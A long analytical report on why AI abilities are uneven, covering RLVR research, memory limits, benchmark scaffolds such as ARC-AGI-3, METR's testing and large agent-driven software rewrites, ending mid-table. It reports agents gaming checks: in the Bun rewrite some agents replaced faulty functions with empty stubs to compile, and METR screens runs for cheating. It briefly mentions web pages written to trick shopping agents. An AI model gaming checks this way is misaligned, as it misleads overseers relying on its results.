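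RLVR can teach a model to do something it had failed at in more than a hundred attempts, but the developers had to build a reward that guided it to the solution. They could do this for programs, which come with tests that allow partial credit, but a business strategy has no similar series of small checks.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles much of the evidence. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if the model's original training had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of the model's ability, neither too easy nor too hard. Standard mathematics and code problems are common in training data, which may be why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities there. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar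 view as the current consensus.

Cai, Fang and colleagues tested five models from three families in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a replication that supports both sides. Ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues.

They then added a little help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they tested the model 256 times on each problem and chose 20 problems that it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained it on worked solutions to those 20, then used reinforcement learning on a wider selection. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models. About 60 worked solutions seem to have made a large difference. But the solutions brought in outside knowledge, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have found the same methods.

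The distinction between improving an old ability and adding a new one also matters less for long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task is one in ten billion. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, that chance becomes 35%. The base model could already do every step, but nobody could have found a complete solution by sampling it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly describes earlier training as supplying the basic skills and reinforcement learning as strengthening and combining them.

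### Does mathematical practice carry over?

Sutskever's explanation concerns whether practice on one kind of task helps with others. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made corresponding gains on other tasks. This fits the comparison to a student who has practised for one contest.

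Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning generally carried over well to other subjects, while training on worked solutions often made the model worse at general tasks. The student analogy therefore seems to fit training on worked solutions better than it fits reinforcement learning, although Sutskever had reinforcement learning in mind.

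Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one can add abilities that ordinary RLVR doesn't, but it can also damage abilities the model already has. Cai and colleagues mention this risk as a reason to use so few worked solutions.

The results in the table from Yue and colleagues show a limit even within mathematics. During the first 150 steps, the model improved about as much on new problems as on those it trained on. During the next 300, it gained 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. The later training mostly taught it about those 2,000 training problems. A larger and more varied set would probably have delayed this gap.

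How far practice carries over also depends on how different the new task is. Sun and colleagues tested this with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After training, models did well on harder versions of a familiar problem and could often combine skills they had learned separately, such as handling a rotating container and a rotating object in the same simulation. They still did badly on problems that required a different idea, such as recognising that certain starting conditions make the ball repeat its path forever.

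These experiments support a weaker version of Sutskever's claim. Models generalise, sometimes quite widely, but less reliably when a problem calls for a new approach. The experiments mostly didn't train people on the same tasks, so they can't show whether models generalise worse than people. They also used models much smaller than the best available at the time.

### No lasting memory

An employee who has spent a year at a company knows which documents are out of date and whom to ask about a problem. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each conversation without this kind of knowledge unless the software around it supplies notes.

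Patel has long argued that this is a major limitation. In the interview with Sutskever, he said that a researcher can learn from a mentor by talking, reading code and seeing how the mentor thinks, without anyone having to design a separate reward for each stage. Sutskever agreed that continual learning was important. He pointed out that people also lack most of the knowledge their jobs require and learn it as they work, and he imagined a future AI as a very capable 15-year-old who could learn any profession.

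Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They divided human cognitive ability into ten areas, worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 and the score for on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, but both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories.

The profile makes the gap easy to see, but the totals depend on which areas are included and on weighting them equally. A surgeon and a novelist might weight them very differently. The researchers also regard very long context windows as a workaround for the lack of memory, so they give little credit for what a good scaffold can do with notes, though an employer might care only whether the work gets done.

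If missing memory is a large part of the problem, a model that could learn on the job should improve most at work that depends on months of experience. METR's small comparison of software maintainers with outside contractors suggests that such experience is valuable. But lasting memory would do little to fix a model's inability to read a clock. The Vending-Bench agents' poor use of their notes suggests that a model would also need good judgement about what to write down and when to look it up.

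### One weak step

Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) described how a single weakness can stop AI from automating a job even if it does nearly everything else very well. Mollick calls such a weakness a bottleneck.

His best example is a set of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 of these in two days, which they estimated would normally take about 12 years of work. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and extracted data more accurately than human reviewers, though it couldn't open supplementary files or email the studies' authors for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

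Coey gives a simple model of this, in which a job's chance of success is again the product of the chances at each step. If q_AI and q_H are the chances that AI and a person succeed at a step, and each step goes to whichever is better, then the chance for the whole job is

∏ max(q_AI, q_H)

In a hypothetical job with five steps, AI has a 99% chance of success at four of them and a 20% chance at the fifth, while a person has an 80% chance at each.

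| Who does the work | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 19% |
| Person alone | 33% |
| AI for four steps, person for the fifth | 77% |
| AI alone, after its four strong steps improve to 99.9% | 20% |
| AI alone, after its weak step improves to 90% | 86% |

Improving the AI where it was already strong makes almost no difference, while fixing the weak step makes it far better than the person. This also shows why people and AI can do well together. But Coey notes that some jobs are hard to split into steps. If each part that can be handed over mixes things AI does well with things it does badly, much of the gain disappears.

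Mollick expects developers to concentrate on bottlenecks once they become obvious, which makes progress sudden. He calls these bottlenecks "reverse salients", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for problems that hold back an entire technical system. For example, until late 2025, AI models usually made presentations by writing code, and the slides were dull. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro could draw each slide as a picture with readable text, which removed much of the problem at once.

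If Mollick is right, an average benchmark score will be a poor guide to which jobs AI can do, because a small improvement at a bottleneck can matter more than a large one elsewhere. His explanation is convincing for the Cochrane reviews, but he chose his examples to illustrate the idea and didn't measure how often progress comes in jumps. Some bottlenecks also have nothing to do with AI's abilities. However quickly AI finds a promising compound, a drug company still has to recruit patients for trials and wait for a regulator's decision.

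### Will the gaps last?

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that large differences between AI's abilities may persist. She accepted that AI kept getting better and might eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she thought some abilities could arrive much later than others, and that the order would matter.

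Toner gave four reasons. The first was that some work is hard to check. Her example was planning children's summer camps, which involves dates, friends and reviews. The planning doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to score automatically to produce a reward.

Some work also depends on information that is difficult to give to a model. Software engineers can paste in their code, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown has to use several awkward systems, spot outdated guidance, and know which people to email and which to call. Toner thinks a model built to do all this would be hard to reuse elsewhere.

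AI is also less dependable when somebody is trying to make it fail. A scientist working with an AI model has no opponent, but a shopping agent may come across a web page written to trick it, and a military system has an enemy with strong reasons to attack it.

Toner's last reason was that even tasks people can do remotely may rely on experience of physical work. Her husband, a chemist, builds and adjusts his own equipment. A senior scientist could advise him well over a video call because of decades spent in laboratories. Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience could advise him well.

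Toner contrasts this with the expectation of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could take over any remote job without changes to the workplace. She also describes the view that AI will fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. She considers the clearest example of such expectations to be a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that compares successive models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and eventually an AI researcher.

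Tomas Pueyo, whose drawing Mollick discusses, makes a different argument for optimism. He argues that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows quickly, so AI could eventually surpass people even at the tasks it does worst, while still being very uneven. Mollick replies that AI's abilities may never cover all human work, for instance if memory proves much harder to build than developers expect. Coey is more confident about science and sees little reason why scientific taste and judgement should be harder for AI than other abilities that evolution favoured.

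Toner's four obstacles are plausible, but their existence doesn't show how long they will last. Some of her evidence was also already dated. She cited models that correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to count how often two lines crossed, and she acknowledged that these models were about a year old when she gave the talk. The argument that AI research will fill the gaps also has a weakness, because AI may first become good at the parts of research with clear scores. It could then speed up progress where models are already strong, while people would still choose the experiments for some time.

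### How the explanations fit together

The explanations based on training emphasis and weak generalisation depend on each other, because the first explains where the models are strong and the second explains why those strengths don't spread further. If practice in mathematics improved everything equally, it would hardly matter which tasks developers chose. Karpathy's account includes this point, since he expects performance on tasks that can't be verified to improve only through generalisation or weaker methods.

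The experiments support this combination better than either idea in its extreme form. Sun and colleagues built a suitable reward and used it to teach a model something it had previously failed at completely, but their models still struggled with problems that needed a new idea.

Missing memory is compatible with both, and also with Mollick's account of bottlenecks, since it is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Mollick mainly explains the consequences of unevenness, so he could be right whatever caused it. Toner's forecast relies partly on Karpathy's point about checking, but her points about opponents and physical experience would stand even if the problem of checking were solved.

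The explanations differ mainly on the remedy and the pace of change. If the unevenness comes mostly from what developers emphasize in training, they can keep adding tasks and fill one gap after another. If Sutskever is right, models trained this way will keep failing at tasks their developers didn't anticipate. Scores on tasks that developers have targeted can't show which view is right, because they should rise under both. Results on tasks unlike anything in the training are the most informative, but outsiders rarely know which tasks those are.

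## Mid-2025 to 2026: how much weakness came from the testing

A low score can reflect the way testers ran a model as well as the model's abilities. To separate the two, testers can keep the model fixed, change one part of the set-up, such as the scaffold, memory, tools or computing budget, and run the test again. If people score S_h, and the model scores S_0 before the change and S_1 after it, the change closes this share of the gap:

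(S_1 − S_0) / (S_h − S_0)

If changing the test set-up raises a model's score from 20% to 50% on a test where people score 80%, the change has closed half the gap. The other half may be a real weakness, or a better set-up that nobody has tried might close it. These experiments can therefore show that a weakness is smaller than it looked, but they can't easily show that what remains is real. If a scaffold contains the method for solving the task, the higher score also overstates the model's ability, because it partly reflects the work of the engineer who wrote the scaffold.

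### Apple's long puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

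The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the version that doesn't reason at length. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but on the hardest every model scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

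*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test required models to write out every move. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two tokens per move, which is too few to write one down. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

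This preliminary test shows that the models knew the method. It is weaker evidence that they could carry it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had probably seen many solutions.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for k people can get n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is no more than 2k − 1. Apple used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, and a score of zero on them doesn't measure a model's reasoning.

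Compounding error may also explain part of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that made each move with 99.9% accuracy and never corrected a mistake would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle 2%. On a graph, those results would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stayed the same.

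Part of Apple's finding still stands. A ten-disk puzzle takes only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within 64,000 tokens, so the output limit can't explain failures at that size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used only the Tower of Hanoi to avoid impossible puzzles, also found that token limits were not the main constraint. The output limit and the impossible puzzles also don't explain why the models thought less while they still had tokens to spare.

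The reasoning models of early 2025 were therefore unreliable at following long, exact procedures without tools. GPT-5 later worked through more than 2,000 steps of the running-total task, so this limit wasn't permanent. The puzzles are also weak evidence about practical work, where a model can usually write and run a program.

### Playing Pokémon with and without a map

In live streams during 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck partway through Pokémon Red, while Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game. But different developers had built the two models' scaffolds. Claude worked mostly from screenshots and its own notes. Gemini's scaffold also read the game's memory to give it a text map of explored areas, and it had specialised helpers for planning routes. Because the model and the scaffold both differed, it isn't clear from the streams which was responsible for Gemini's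 success.

A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished Pokémon FireRed (a remake of Red) without the map, using only the picture on the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The maps used in 2025 probably made up for a real weakness in reading the screen, which newer models have largely overcome, at least in this game.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

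OpenAI mentioned Pokémon because the same model had done surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of much simpler games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 new games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the internet should be of little use.

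Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when it reports that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game was solved by someone. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored about 48%.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

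(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

This makes low scores hard to interpret, because a model that gets stuck early can score nearly as high as one that finishes the game. A model that matches people on the first two of five levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. A model that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

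When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

OpenAI looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found two problems with the official scaffold. After every action, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of the model's early moves.

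OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people, the two settings closed 72% of the gap:

(38.3 − 13.3) / (48 − 13.3) = 0.72

In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

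This is unusually strong evidence that the testing caused much of the weakness, because the model and the games stayed the same. The settings contain no advice about the games. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them, so the official scaffold had tested the model under unfamiliar conditions. However, OpenAI stood to benefit from the result and didn't publish a separate score for each setting.

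Chollet accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers a scaffold off limits if someone built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and testers report them along with the cost.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which people often compare with the 38.3%, come from a different set of 55 games that the foundation keeps semi-private. It isn't clear which set is easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize describes them as harder in its current testing policy. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games.

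### GPT-6 Astra and the standing in December

OpenAI's next major model made a similar test possible on the semi-private games. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its usual minimal scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It also used a second scaffold with the provider's own features for saving reasoning and condensing history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

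| Reasoning effort | Minimal scaffold | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize does one run per setting, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the difference between the columns is much larger. Astra did far better with no extra reasoning and good memory than with maximum reasoning and poor memory. The best run with the memory features also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

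The top row doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation. Astra's score rose by 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when it presumably had little private reasoning to save. Condensing the history may therefore matter more than keeping the reasoning, but ARC Prize didn't test the features separately.

With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, so the weakness is gone, at least on this test.

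Better models contributed more to this progress than better scaffolds. With the minimal scaffold, the score rose by 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in about two months. Adding the memory features raised Astra's best score by another 37 points. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the most widely shared comparison, 7.8% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra, combines the two effects.

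Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standing in early December:

| | Minimal scaffold | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra with the minimal scaffold, but the difference almost disappears when each model has its own memory features. The first column shows how well a model performs when it has to decide for itself what to write down, while the second is more useful to customers who want to know what a product can do.

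Even a perfect score has limited meaning because, as ARC Prize notes, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize isn't claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's next benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas.

### Scaffolds built for one test

General memory settings differ greatly from a scaffold that an engineer designs around particular games. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on games the researchers had not seen. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a scaffold from Duke University and 0% without it. In another, it scored 0% either way.

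The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and choose valid actions, so the test's format wasn't what had stopped it. The second shows that a good strategy for some games may help little with others. A score of 100% on the public games can also be almost meaningless, because the foundation has released a program that achieves it by replaying human moves.

This matters for NVIDIA's claim that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches the model's score on the semi-private ones. NVIDIA describes the system as general-purpose, and it may well have helped a lot, but those two scores don't measure how much.

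The ARC Prize competition is a better test of specialised systems because the organisers keep its games secret. Entries must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

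Frieder's agents test guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together. The improvement over the 0.50% that the best model scored in March shows how much people can get from a fairly small model when they know what kind of test it will be given, but it doesn't show that the same system would learn other unfamiliar tasks.

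The boundary between a model and its scaffold also changes, because a technique that counts as outside help one year may be an ordinary part of the model a year or two later. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points out that chain-of-thought reasoning began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, before OpenAI developed it and built it into o1.

### How METR prepares a model for testing

METR tries to get a model to perform as well as it can before measuring its time horizon, without building a scaffold that works only on METR's test. Its staff first check that the model runs properly and study how it behaves. They then try it on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to ability, like repeatedly calling a tool in the wrong format.

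The score comes from a separate, larger set of tasks. The separation guards against the problem with the Duke scaffold, which worked very well on the tasks its authors had seen and failed on others. METR runs the model six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens.

METR then checks whether the model had enough tokens, because too few would make it look too weak. It also uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find runs in which the agent got a high score by cheating, because cheating would make the model look too strong. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

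This is more careful than running every model through one fixed scaffold, but it requires judgement. METR's staff may understand one company's models better than another's, and they can't try every scaffold. A time horizon is therefore closer to a lower limit on what a model could do on these tasks than to an exact measurement, although undetected cheating would inflate it.

### Scores that are too high

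A model can look better than it is if it saw the test questions in training. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, than on the 2024 exam, although people did better. The 2025 exam was therefore probably no harder, and the models may have seen the 2024 questions in training.

The ARC Prize Foundation found a more direct clue when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stands for which colour. Yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

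That doesn't mean the model had seen the hidden puzzles, since many public ones use the same colours. The foundation is concerned that developers can generate similar puzzles in huge numbers. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one from training, even if nobody leaked it. The foundation believes this has happened to its first two benchmarks, whether or not any developer intended it.

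For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones. It also requires companies to agree not to keep data from the tests, and it tracks the gap between scores on the public and semi-private games, where a sudden change would be a warning. These precautions are sensible, but a company could still gain an advantage without breaking any rule by training its model on thousands of similar games.

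Benchmarks, METR's among them, also tend to include the tasks that are easiest to score. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that scores well on the tasks METR measures may not be equally good at the rest.

Faulty tests can distort scores in either direction. Albayaydh and colleagues cite audits that found weak tests and leaked solutions in agent benchmarks. Suppose that a model solves a share s of the tasks, and that each wrong solution has a chance w of passing anyway. The reported score is

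s + (1 − s)w

If w is 20%, a model that really solves half the tasks scores 60%, and one that solves 90% scores 92%. Bad tests raise the weaker model's score more, so a real improvement of 40 points looks like one of 32. Impossible tasks lower scores instead. If a tenth of the tasks have no solution, even a perfect model can't score more than 90%, and people may mistake the missing tenth for a lasting weakness.

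### Weaknesses that better elicitation didn't remove

Better elicitation helped most when a model had already worked something out and the scaffold discarded it. The form of the memory also matters. The Vending-Bench agents could search their old notes but used them badly, whereas OpenAI's settings automatically kept information in the model's context.

Outside programs can also make up for a model's poor checking. Albayaydh and colleagues discuss TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip of several days within a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 met many individual constraints, but only 0.6% of its final plans met all of them. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. Adding programs that checked the plans and reported errors raised the best result to about 65%, but this method works only when someone can state the constraints precisely enough for a program to check.

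More computing time is a less dependable remedy. In another study that Albayaydh and colleagues describe, researchers gave ten leading agents longer to reason or more attempts at each task on a general-purpose benchmark. Neither change reliably improved the results. Longer reasoning stopped helping once the agents had too much text to keep track of. When given more attempts, the agents couldn't reliably identify which one had worked, the same problem OpenAI's o1-ioi had at the programming olympiad. A better scaffold can save a good answer, but it can choose that answer only if the model or a program can identify it as good.

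This makes performance on judgement tasks hard to improve through elicitation alone. Giving an agent a project's style guide and a longer memory may make its code easier to accept. But if the agent can't tell a useful change from a pointless one, a person or a better model has to make that decision.

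## 2026: day-long software work and research mathematics

In early 2025, the best model METR had tested had an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. A year later, the best models were finishing tasks that take a full day. During 2026, AI agents also rewrote large programs and produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024, models had been strong at mathematics but weak at long tasks, and that gap was now much smaller. But nearly all the long tasks that agents did well had results a computer could check.

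### Near the end of METR's scale

Most of the tasks METR used to measure its first time horizons took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and more long tasks. In its progress report for that winter, METR described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do so many of the tasks that the set no longer distinguished well between them.

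Three Anthropic models show how quickly this happened:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, tested in March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and the figures for Mythos Preview come from Tokenfeed, an AI news site. The intervals overlap so much that the one for Opus 4.5 includes the central estimates for both later models, mainly because METR has too few long tasks. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and Tokenfeed reported that only five are as long as the estimate for Mythos Preview. When METR added that model to its page in May,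 it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change an estimate a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving these out lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from four machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, which Opus 4.6 solved 86% to 100% of the time, up from 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at optimisation problems of this kind, so the high scores are probably genuine.

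Failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimates. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was only 9 hours, because the fitted curve was steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The same effect may partly explain an odd result for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, even though its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published. Opus 4.5 was much better than older models at hard tasks but not noticeably more reliable.

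Counting the long tasks a model solves avoids the problems of curve-fitting. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Some of the task lengths are guesses, but the count is good evidence that models could do at least some day-long work. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview could do much longer tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's release, notes that it completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours, though three tasks are far too few to estimate a horizon.

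### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher because growth might have sped up recently.

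On 5 March she wrote that this forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to Cotra's January median, which suggests that her January forecast was less wrong than it looked in March. But they used new and harder tasks, so their result doesn't show which of her forecasts was better.

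Cotra also questioned whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for projects lasting weeks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and teams always divide projects that take years. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts.

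She doubted that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a task list doesn't capture, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams do.

Many programmers changed their minds about coding agents at about the same time. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, has collected examples of programmers who date the change to the models of November 2025. Karpathy wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, used AI to convert a large data set for a friend and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the work. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents,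 repeatedly tried to make them fail by giving them projects that would have taken him months, but they kept succeeding.

Such impressions deserve some caution, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Finished software that other people use is better evidence.

### Rewriting large programs

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, catches many of these mistakes.

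In May 2026, agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising, at a cost of about $165,000. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which develops Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

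Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express the patterns in Bun's code in Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the other agents. Sumner tried the process on three files, then extended it to all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

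At first, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves to fix. They then ran Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million checks, and fixed the failures. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

The agents needed more supervision than this outline suggests. Within minutes of starting on the full set of files, they were undoing one another's work because several were using the same copy of the code. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand.

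The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a necessary step from the released version of the program but kept it in the version used for debugging. The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own installation.

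Two other projects illustrate how much the conditions matter. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. At OpenAI, three engineers used the company's Codex agents to build a new internal product without existing code.

| Project | Size | Time | People | AI cost |
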